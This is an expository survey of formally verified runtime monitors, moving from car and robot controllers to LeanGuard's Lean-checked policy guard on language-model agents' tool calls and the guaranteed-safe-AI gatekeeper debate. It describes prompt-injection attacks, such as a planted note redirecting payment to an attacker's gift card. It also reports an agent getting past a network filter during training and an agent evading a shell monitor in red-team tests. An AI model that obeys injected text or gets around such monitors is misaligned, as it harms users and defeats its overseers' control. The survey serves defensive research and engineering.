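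None of this shows whether a language model will ever produce a harmful answer, or whether a classifier of similar size will catch every harmful answer. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times as large as the biggest network in the 2026 competition, and over a million times as large as its biggest vision transformer. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

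By late 2026, none of the methods described here had come close to proving such a property for a network of that size. Faster verifiers would help with robustness, but someone would still have to define what makes a text harmful. For now, developers who want a proof need a rule they can define outside the network, such as a limit on the actions it may take.

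## Monitors around a learned controller in a physical system

A neural network that drives a car may be far too large to verify, but engineers don't need to mention the network to state the rule that the car must not hit an obstacle. They can then leave the network unverified and put a runtime monitor between it and the motor to check each action just before it takes effect. If the monitor accepts the action, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car uses a fallback, such as full braking.

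Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes it as a separation of capability from authority. The network is the skilled driver, but it controls the car only while the monitor's conditions hold. The fallback that takes over otherwise can drive badly, as long as it keeps the car safe and is simple enough to verify.

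The spending check only had to add two numbers and compare the sum with a limit. A car keeps moving after each check, so its monitor also has to predict where the car will be at the next one.

### When a car may accelerate

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and the monitor runs at least once every 0.1 seconds. A car with speed v that brakes at rate B needs v²/(2B) to stop, which is 10 m here.

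The monitor has to allow for more than those 10 m, because it can't intervene again for up to 0.1 seconds. If the car accelerates during that time, it covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs another 10.404 m to stop, so the monitor should allow acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 11.414 m away.

If the obstacle is 11.2 m away, a monitor that considered only the current braking distance would allow the car to accelerate. At the next check, 10.19 m would remain. Even with full braking, the car would hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s.

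For a distance d, an acceleration A and a time T between checks, the rule is:

```text
d  >  vT + AT²/2  +  (v + AT)²/2B
```

It adapts a model of a train from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The inequality here is strict because the car mustn't touch the obstacle, whereas the train may stop exactly at the end of its permitted track.

### Why the car stays safe

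The proof uses this invariant:

```text
d  >  v²/2B
```

This means the car can still stop in time if it brakes now. To show that the invariant still holds at the next check, the proof covers both actions.

If the car brakes, its distance to the obstacle and its braking distance shrink by the same amount. For example, after braking from 10 m/s for 0.1 seconds, the car has moved 0.975 m and slowed to 9.5 m/s. Its braking distance has also fallen by 0.975 m, from 10 m to 9.025 m.

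The car accelerates only if the monitor has confirmed that the invariant will hold after 0.1 seconds. The invariant will also hold if the next check comes sooner, because the car will have travelled a shorter distance and gained less speed.

By induction, the invariant holds at every check, however long the journey. Braking preserves the invariant, so the monitor always has a safe fallback.

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems like this one. Its logic, called differential dynamic logic, describes programs that alternate with continuous motion. The safety theorem has this form:

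```text
start  →  [ (control ; motion)* ] safe
```

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the property holds after every possible run. `motion` consists of differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate the controller has chosen.

`control` lists the permitted actions without specifying which one the car will take. The theorem therefore covers any controller that chooses only from those actions, including a neural network. The user usually has to supply the invariant, and for simple models KeYmaera X can then often complete the proof automatically.

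### Deriving the monitor from the model

An engineer who writes the monitor by hand could still get the formula wrong. In *ModelPlex* (2016), Mitsch and Platzer describe a way to derive the monitor from the verified model, with a proof that the two agree.

ModelPlex starts with the question of whether the model's controller has a run from the measured state to the state the real controller proposes. KeYmaera X then removes the programming constructs from this question, one logical step at a time, until only an arithmetic formula remains. A computer can evaluate this formula quickly while the system runs.

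Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must not overflow. If a tank with a capacity of m litres holds x litres, and the next check comes within ε seconds, the monitor permits an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε litres per second. With 99.5 litres in a 100-litre tank and a check every 2 seconds, the limit is 0.25 litres per second. The controller may choose any inflow up to that limit, or drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second.

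ModelPlex can also derive a monitor for the plant, the engineering term for the physical part of a system. This plant monitor checks whether sensor readings fit the model of the physical world. The theorem about the car relies on differential equations, so it applies to a real car only if those equations describe the car and road well enough.

### VeriPhy: from equations to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula over real numbers, which someone must still turn into a program. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) automated this step in *VeriPhy* and used three proof assistants to prove that the machine code preserves the safety result.

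| Proof assistant | What it proves |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | The model is safe, and so is a program that combines the monitors with the fallback |
| Isabelle/HOL | A checker for KeYmaera X's proofs is sound, and so is the replacement of real numbers by 32-bit integers |
| HOL4 | The CakeML program and its machine code carry out the monitored program correctly |

VeriPhy stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the monitor uses the fallback unless the result is true. A sum that is too large becomes infinity instead of wrapping around, so the overflow that defeated the spending check can't happen here.

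The verified checker took 6.5 seconds to recheck the robot's safety proof. Bohrer and colleagues estimated that Isabelle/HOL would have needed days for proofs of this size (about 200,000 steps).

VeriPhy's trusted code base includes the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), an arithmetic solver, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. VeriPhy also relies on a hand translation of some definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4. Its proof assumes that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. The seL4 kernel can provide this isolation.

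Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. The VeriPhy monitor allows driving only if the robot can't reach the obstacle before the next check, even at top speed. Checks are up to 0.22 seconds apart, so the robot needs at least 5.5 cm of clearance. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one rolls on for about 2.5 cm, so the team built this margin into the distance readings.

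In one test, a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from it, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. The robot drove only in a straight line in these tests. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 follow-up on ground robots that drive from one waypoint to the next.

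### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards it receives. This is dangerous on a real road, because the program may have to crash a car before it learns to avoid crashes.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, limited a learning program to actions that a verified model permits. They proved that the safety guarantee still holds when the program learns, as long as the observed world matches the model. In a simple simulation of cruise control, the program kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

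If the observations stop matching the model, their program stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to a situation the model describes. This is sensible, but the safety theorem no longer applies. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that no existing formal method for safe learning gave guarantees when its assumptions about the environment were false. It proposes a method that doesn't depend on having a single correct model at design time.

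### Networks that never need correcting

A monitor corrects a bad action while the system runs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead try to prove in advance that the network will never propose one. They give a neural-network verifier this question:

```text
Is there a state in which the invariant holds
but the monitor would reject the network's action?
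```

If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the network always acts as the verified model permits, so the safety theorem covers the network for an unlimited time. Other tools track the network and the physics together over time, and their guarantees usually cover only seconds of operation.

The question often involves squares, such as v² in the braking rule, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines. This can produce false alarms, so they check each suspected violation against the exact formula.

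Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks belong to the same family of collision-avoidance systems as ACAS Xu. Each handles the case where the pilot was last given a particular piece of advice, because the right advice depends on what the pilot is already doing. The analysis covered encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

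Only two of the eight networks were safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six each gave unsafe advice in 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of their input space. In one example, the pilot had been told to climb and the network then advised a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. These failures were avoidable, because safe advice exists wherever the invariant holds. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a less complete search found unsafe advice even from the two networks that had passed.

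The team also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts, a flaw that ordinary testing had not revealed.

The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU units, so a large driving network would still need a runtime monitor. Even for a small network, the proof depends on the model of the physics.

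### When detection comes too late

Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 5. The obstacle is 11.5 m away, so the monitor allows the car to accelerate. At the next check, the car is travelling at 10.2 m/s with 10.49 m left, and the monitor triggers full braking.

After another 0.1 seconds, the car should have slowed to 9.7 m/s, but its speed is still 10 m/s. A plant monitor that compares these numbers can raise an alarm immediately. By then the obstacle is 9.48 m away and the car needs 25 m to stop on ice, so it will hit the obstacle at almost 8 m/s. The monitor detected the problem as soon as braking made it measurable, but the car was already going too fast before the first check.

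Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, because engineers can then build in enough margin. Without that limit, the monitor can detect a departure at the next check, but the fallback is only a best effort.

Some plant monitors also miss departures from the model that would have given an early warning. Sensor readings never match the model's predictions exactly, so a strict comparison would cause constant false alarms. VeriPhy's plant monitor for the robot checks only what the safety proof needs. If the robot drives at 25 cm/s for 0.2 seconds, the monitor accepts any new distance of at least 0.5 cm.

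Suppose the robot is 45 cm from an obstacle that starts moving towards it at 100 cm/s. After 0.2 seconds, the distance is 20 cm. According to the model, it should be at least 40 cm, but the plant monitor accepts 20 cm, and the other monitor lets the robot keep driving. They collide 0.16 seconds later, before the next check. The theorem remains true because it guarantees safety only up to the last check that the plant monitor accepted.

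Bohrer and colleagues simulated a malicious obstacle and large sensor errors, and the plant monitor raised an alarm in both cases. The outcome is less clear. They write in the text that the emergency stop kept the robot safe, but in the caption of the accompanying graph they write that the environment caused a collision.

A fallback also has to exist in every state the system can reach. If a pedestrian steps onto the road 8 m in front of the car, no permitted action can prevent a collision, because the car needs 10 m to stop. The model excludes this case by assuming that the obstacle is stationary and that the car sees it in time. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that stays safe while it keeps moving.

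### Errors in the sensors

The braking rule uses the true distance and speed, but the monitor has only measurements. If the distance reading may be 0.3 m too high, the monitor has to add 0.3 m to the required distance. A speed error can matter more, because the rule squares the speed. If the car might be travelling at 10.5 m/s when the sensor shows 10 m/s, the required distance grows from 11.414 m to 12.509 m.

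VeriPhy treats each sensor reading as exact, although its pairs of lower and upper limits could in principle represent sensor errors. The robot's distance sensor was off by up to 3 cm, which the team handled with an extra safety margin. The sensor also had a detection rate of about 94%, and a margin doesn't help when it misses an obstacle. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about the true state.

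An attacker who controls the readings is a harder problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, reports that every guarantee its researchers knew of assumed the monitor's errors were zero or random.

### The cost of caution

Engineers can protect the car from ice by assuming the worst braking it might ever have. The monitor then becomes much more restrictive, even on a dry road. At 10 m/s, the braking rule gives these distances:

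| Braking the model assumes | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 11.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 14.0 m |
| 3 m/s² | 18.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 27.0 m |

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) measured how frequent intervention can reduce performance. It compared a different kind of monitor from ModelPlex's with a new method that repairs a system's safety proof once for each new obstacle. In 200 runs of one test, the monitored system succeeded 97% of the time and took 573 seconds in total, while the system with the repaired proof always succeeded and took 96 seconds. The monitored system also earned about 6% less reward. The monitor intervened between 241 and 1,354 times, depending on the test. The researchers were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

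Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback by having the monitor refine its model of the physical world while the system runs. The model contains unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train responds to its brakes. The monitor starts with cautious limits on these quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive. Using KeYmaera X, they prove in advance that the system is safe for any correct limits, and that tighter limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

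Measurements are noisy, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The engineers set a total risk, for example one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. Once the total is used up, the limits stay fixed. The theorem is that the probability of the system ever becoming unsafe is at most this total.

The learning program may choose which measurements to combine, but it must choose without access to their values. Otherwise, it could measure the brakes many times and keep only the best result, which could cause the monitor to allow a higher speed than the brakes can handle.

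This method still needs a correct description of what can vary and how. In one example, the track's slope is unknown, but the model limits how quickly it can change with distance, so measuring it at one point narrows the possible slopes nearby. If a road can turn from dry asphalt to ice within a metre, even perfect measurements of the brakes on the dry part wouldn't make it safe to assume strong braking ahead.

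## LeanGuard: a proved policy check on the tool calls of language-model agents

A car's monitor enforces a rule about distances and speeds, which sensors can measure. A shop that uses a language model for customer service has other kinds of rules, such as allowing the agent to exchange an order only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has agreed to the exchange. The shop can look up the owner in its database, but whether the customer has agreed depends on the earlier conversation.

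*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor for language-model agents. LeanGuard intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules written in Lean, and forwards it to the tool only if the rules allow it.

### An exchange in an online shop

Suppose a customer asks to exchange a delivered item for one with a different price. While looking up the order, the agent reads a note that an attacker has planted in the data. According to the note, the customer has already approved the exchange and wants to settle the difference with a particular gift card, which belongs to the attacker. An unguarded agent may simply obey. LeanGuard first checks the shop's requirements:

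| Requirement | Call with the attacker's card | Call after the customer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the logged-in customer | Met | Met |
| The order has arrived | Met | Met |
| The agent has looked up the order's status | Met | Met |
| Nobody has exchanged this order before | Met | Met |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | Not met | Met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | Not met | Met |

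The note doesn't help the attacker, because text returned by a tool never counts as evidence. LeanGuard takes its facts from its own journal of earlier events and from an adapter, ordinary code that reads the shop's database. LeanGuard refuses the call and reports to the agent which requirements failed. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms the exchange on a trusted screen, and the corrected call passes.

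Each confirmation applies to one action with particular arguments and works only once, so the agent can't get approval for one exchange and use it for another.

### The decision

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. The decision on a call is:

```text
allow  exactly when  some permit holds
                and  every requirement that applies holds
                and  no forbid applies
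                and  no relevant rule produces an error
```

A forbid overrides any permit, as in Cedar, and so does an unmet requirement. The shop's policy has one permit for all the agent's tools and uses requirements for everything else.

The condition about errors covers missing data. Suppose a rule requires that the order is not cancelled, but the adapter can't find the order's status. LeanGuard refuses the call, whereas a carelessly written program might treat "cancelled" as false, conclude that "not cancelled" is true, and approve it. Cedar, unlike LeanGuard, ignores a policy that produces an error.

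### Rules about the past

Rules can refer to earlier events through three operators. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | A property held at the preceding relevant event | The agent's last step was to show the customer the price |
| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | The agent has looked up this order |
| SINCE | A condition has held ever since some event | The customer has stayed logged in since the identity check |

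A rule can limit an operator to a period of time, or to events about the same customer, conversation or order. Suppose the agent looks up order A, then order B, and then tries to exchange A. A rule requiring the previous event to be a lookup of the order being exchanged fails, because the previous event was the lookup of B. If the rule considers only events about A, it holds, because the previous one was the lookup of A.

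LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool runs, so an exchange that the rules allow only once counts as used even if the agent receives no report of whether it succeeded. This avoids the problem with the Dogwood rule that counted only completed transfers.

### The theorem

A program that evaluates the rules is easy to get wrong, because it must handle these operators together with time limits and missing data. Sankar and colleagues therefore gave the rules a separate mathematical definition, using a Lean library for linear temporal logic, a logic for describing sequences of events. Most of the library's operators, such as "eventually", refer to the future. The team listed each history from the newest event to the oldest, so moving forward along the list means going back in time, and "once" becomes "eventually".

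The main theorem is:

```text
for every policy, every call and every history,
if LeanGuard allows the call,
then the call satisfies the policy's mathematical definition
```

The team also proved the converse, so LeanGuard never refuses a call that satisfies the definition. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, and individual calls need no proof. Unlike Cedar's authorizer, LeanGuard runs the same Lean definitions that the theorem describes, but its users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

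### The cost in customer service

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy. Sankar and colleagues turned the parts of its retail, airline and telecom policies that concern tools into 45 rules, which took 583 lines of Lean. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Every model did the tasks without the guard, with a guard that only reported that a call had not run, and with a guard that gave feedback on why.

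Without the guard, at least 33 calls that the rules forbid took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher, because the team couldn't tell afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard, no forbidden call took effect. That result was certain in advance, because the guard forwards only calls that the rules allow. The experiment is more informative about how often agents still completed their tasks:

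| Tasks | No guard | Guard without feedback | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but the guard probably made retail tasks harder. When the team ran one model four times on a smaller set of tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9% without the guard to 75.0% with it. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls in the main experiment, which may explain part of the loss.

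Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of refused actions that agents completed after meeting a missing requirement, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

LeanGuard's developers also wrote a search for permitted alternatives to a refused call. Suppose an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent asks to spend 70, as in the spending check. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40, with a proof that the policy permits it. Unsuitable arguments had caused 252 of the recorded refusals, and the search found an alternative for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The team ran the search only after the conversations had ended, so it is unclear how much it would help a working agent.

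### Attacks on an agent that could only read

DTap is a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions it should not follow. A direct attack puts these instructions in the request itself, while an indirect attack hides them in data that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues used seven of DTap's 14 domains, including medicine, finance and travel. Their deployment let agents read the customer's own records and public data but authorised no writes, such as bookings or trades.

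| Success rate | No guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct attacks, telecom only | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Legitimate tasks, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

With the guard, agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks that they completed without it. In 992 of these, all medical, the guard blocked the patient's registration, which made later steps fail. Another 810 needed a write that the deployment did not authorise. These figures exclude the 10% of unguarded runs and 14% of guarded runs for which the benchmark gave no verdict.

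The deployment blocked both harmful and legitimate writes, so the fall in successful attacks is weak evidence that the rules can distinguish between them. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this setup overstates the protection. Telecom agents kept their usefulness because their legitimate tasks rarely needed writes. A better test would authorise the writes that legitimate tasks need and measure how many attacks could exploit them.

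### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem assumes nothing about the language model, which may be incompetent or under an attacker's control. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same point about another monitor. It instead assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and interprets it correctly. For LeanGuard, the rules and the record of consent also matter.

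A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. A proof cannot show that they forgot a rule. The team had another language model check the guarded conversations for violations of the written policies, and it flagged 88 conversations. Some of these were false alarms, including 18 cases in which the agent had correctly switched on roaming for a customer abroad. Others involved rules missing from the Lean version, such as a limit on how much extra data a customer could buy in total.

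The adapter has to report the shop's data correctly. If it lists a stranger's order under the customer's name, LeanGuard will treat the customer as the owner. This is like the problem of faulty car sensors, except that a safety margin can't protect against a wrong name.

In these experiments, a language model played the customer, and a separate model call simulated the confirmation screen by judging from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. That call sometimes made mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A real shop could show a button instead, but the protection would then depend on customers reading what they approve.

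LeanGuard also doesn't check what an agent writes to people. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard, it allowed no call that changed data, and in 158 of them it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the agent's replies, which included wrong bill amounts, manipulated diagnoses and requests for card details under false pretences.

Finally, LeanGuard can't stop an action that never reaches it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). LeanGuard reduces this risk by refusing any tool whose effects it can't determine, such as one that runs arbitrary shell commands, but programming agents need such commands for much of their work.

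### Other ways to control agents

*Progent* (2025) presents an enforcer that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, but does not prove the enforcer correct. A language model can write these restrictions for each request and update them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen the restrictions. LeanGuard's rules stayed fixed throughout its experiments.

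Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench. Forbidden calls took effect in 36 conversations with Progent and 28 with no guard, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison can't show the value of LeanGuard's proof, because Progent enforced its own restrictions while the team counted violations of LeanGuard's rules.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a different use of proofs for financial firms, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. An AI system translates a firm's policies into Lean, and Lean's kernel must then accept a proof that each proposed trade complies. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments of its own. Its figure of about 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar and is the running time of a compiled Lean program, not the time the kernel takes to check a proof. In LeanGuard's experiments, checking the proof for an alternative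 call took a median of 8 milliseconds. Rashie and Rashi identify the translation as the main weakness, because the kernel would enforce even a mistranslated policy.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's plan instead of its individual actions. For example, the system can detect that one step needs data that no earlier step produces. This check assumes that the language model carries out each step correctly. The system then examines the record of a run to find where this assumption failed, partly by using another language model as judge. This can help developers improve an agent, but it doesn't block a harmful call before it takes effect.

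### What the proof adds to a tested rule engine

Sankar and colleagues did not compare LeanGuard with an unproved program that enforces the same rules. Such a program would have blocked the same calls if it had evaluated every rule correctly. The problems they found were in the rules, the consent records and the agents' replies, none of which the proof covers.

The proof matters most for rare combinations of events that tests are unlikely to include. Cedar's random tests, for example, missed a bug in its check of group membership. An attacker who can influence an agent over a long conversation may be able to steer it towards such a combination. LeanGuard's proof covers every history, and the shop can change its rules without a new proof. For a few simple rules about the current state of an order, ordinary code with thorough tests would probably protect a shop almost as well. A simple rule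 language also helps. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), uses Datalog, which guarantees that every check reaches a verdict.

Proofs about a particular policy can add more, because even correctly enforced rules can have surprising consequences. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on the list that fits. Someone then widens the first permission, the one for B, to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, which the original policy prevented.

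Their system uses Lean to check whether a change to the permissions preserves every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed. In a test on 51 changes the researchers had written, it approved all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. Passing the check doesn't establish that a change is safe, since raising the limit on emails preserves all the old sequences but also allows an extra email.

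*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves safety properties of a 24-rule policy for programming agents. Its monitor runs each shell command in a temporary copy of the file system, observes the effects, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. If an agent copies a confidential file into a harmless-looking report, the monitor marks the report as confidential too and blocks its upload. One of the seven properties proved in Lean is that data marked secret never leaves the local network, whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes.

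This policy allowed ordinary writes, unlike LeanGuard's deployment in DTap. It blocked all 344 attacks in the main test and interfered with 4.7% of legitimate runs. The test included only actions that the monitor could track, and the researchers had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so performance elsewhere may be worse.

The proofs assume that the monitor describes each command correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested this assumption by asking an AI agent to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After the researchers fixed the gaps they had found, none of the agent's attempts succeeded.

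## The proposal for a verified gatekeeper around advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gatekeeper between an advanced AI system and the world. It would predict how the system's outputs would affect people and things outside the computer, and let an output through only with evidence, ideally a proof, that its effects are acceptable. The monitors LeanGuard and Tether don't make such predictions. LeanGuard's rules concern a shop's records, and Tether's concern files and network traffic. The proposal's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

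Proponents of the approach, called guaranteed safe AI, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

### How the gatekeeper would work

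The design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system schedules the charging of home batteries on a street. The street's cable can carry 100 kilowatts, and each of the eight houses uses between 0 and 10 kilowatts for everything else. A gatekeeper could work like this:

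1. Engineers write the world model, which describes the cable, the houses and the batteries. They also write the specification, which is that the cable never carries more than 100 kilowatts.
2. The AI system proposes a schedule for the next hour, together with a proof certificate.
3. The gatekeeper works out from the schedule, the model and the specification what the certificate has to prove.
4. The gatekeeper checks the certificate. If the check fails, the batteries don't charge.
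5. If the check succeeds, the schedule takes effect for one hour. A monitor compares the measured power with the model and stops the charging if they disagree.

If the schedule charges the batteries at 15 kilowatts, the cable carries at most 80 + 15 = 95 kilowatts, so a proof exists. At 30 kilowatts the total could reach 110, so no proof exists. The model gives only a range for how much power the houses will use, and the proof has to cover every value in that range.

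Often nobody can reduce the risk to zero, so the specification has to allow a small probability of failure. Let π be the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, m the world model, and φ(π, m) the probability, according to m, that the system stays safe. The gatekeeper's condition could then be:

```text
approve π  only if  the verifier shows that  φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999
```

The threshold here is only an example. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose the acceptable risk by collective deliberation.

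Step 4 needs only an ordinary proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so nobody has to understand the AI system or the proof. The kernels of Lean and Rocq are much larger, and their faults matter more when an untrusted AI system writes the proofs. Step 3 works like proof-carrying code, where the host computes the condition from the code it receives, and step 5 resembles the monitor in a car.

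Step 1 is the hard part. RockSalt and the car's monitor also relied on models, but researchers could test RockSalt's processor model against a real chip, and the car's equations described only distance and speed. Dalrymple and colleagues also have medical diagnosis, household robots and climate engineering in mind. Unlike the verified software in the earlier cases, these applications would need models of the human body, of people at home or of the climate, and often a formal definition of harm.

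The gatekeeper has to assume that the world model is correct. If a model of the body omits a drug's side effect, the gatekeeper can accept a valid proof that the drug is safe.

### Degrees of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
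| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing from outside the system |
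| 5 | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Fuzzing that also looks at internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
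| 9 | | | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees, but their definition also allows guarantees that hold only with unlimited computing time. Such a guarantee can be of very little practical use. For example, a program that tries every possible amount on the overflowing spending check would eventually find all the amounts it wrongly approves. But after a million tries, the program has covered only 0.02% of the possibilities, and knowing the exact share still untested is no reason to trust the check.

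A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that no harm occurs in the simulator. With a level 2 specification, the gatekeeper depends on an AI system to decide what counts as harmful, which was also the problem with the chatbot's classifier.

RockSalt and the seL4 kernel already combine a level 3 specification with a level 9 verifier. The disagreement is mainly about how much further the approach can go.

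### The case against

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while safety concerns the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but no proof covered the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but they can't guarantee that a car won't crash.

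Dickson also doubts that anyone can build adequate models of the most serious threats. He thinks scientists would have to simulate a whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years to predict precisely how a new virus affects a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell.

Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Scientists at Google and elsewhere spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data (1.4 million gigabytes). Someone who receives a proof about a machine also has to check whether the actual machine matches the one in the proof, which might mean taking it apart.

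Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, and he likes the idea of using formal tools to extend current practice. But he objects that formal verification has delivered nothing close to what the proposal promises. He considers the parameters of large neural networks intractable to reason about, and he wants a demonstration project rather than more papers. The seL4 kernel supports his scepticism, because even this small program took years to prove correct.

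He also thinks that advocates change the scope of their argument. They defend feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, but explain the work's urgency by talking about the dangers of general AI systems that exist now or will soon. A guarantee for a power grid does little to stop an AI system from manipulating people through conversation.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the runtime monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. His argument that the monitor is pointless for anyone who really believes they have a guarantee is therefore weaker than his others.

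### The replies

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers that a world model can be useful without being precise. It has to be sound, meaning that the possibilities it allows must include whatever really happens. The model of the street was sound without predicting when anyone would boil a kettle. Similarly, a model that shows a virus can't infect people doesn't need to predict how often a patient would cough.

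A sound model can still be too conservative to be useful. The assumption of icy roads made the car's monitor restrictive but still workable. A sound model of how people might react to a paragraph of advice would have to allow almost any reaction, so the gatekeeper would reject almost every paragraph. Hatfield-Dodds's main technical claim is that models of complicated domains can't be both sound and useful, and he is probably right about human behaviour.

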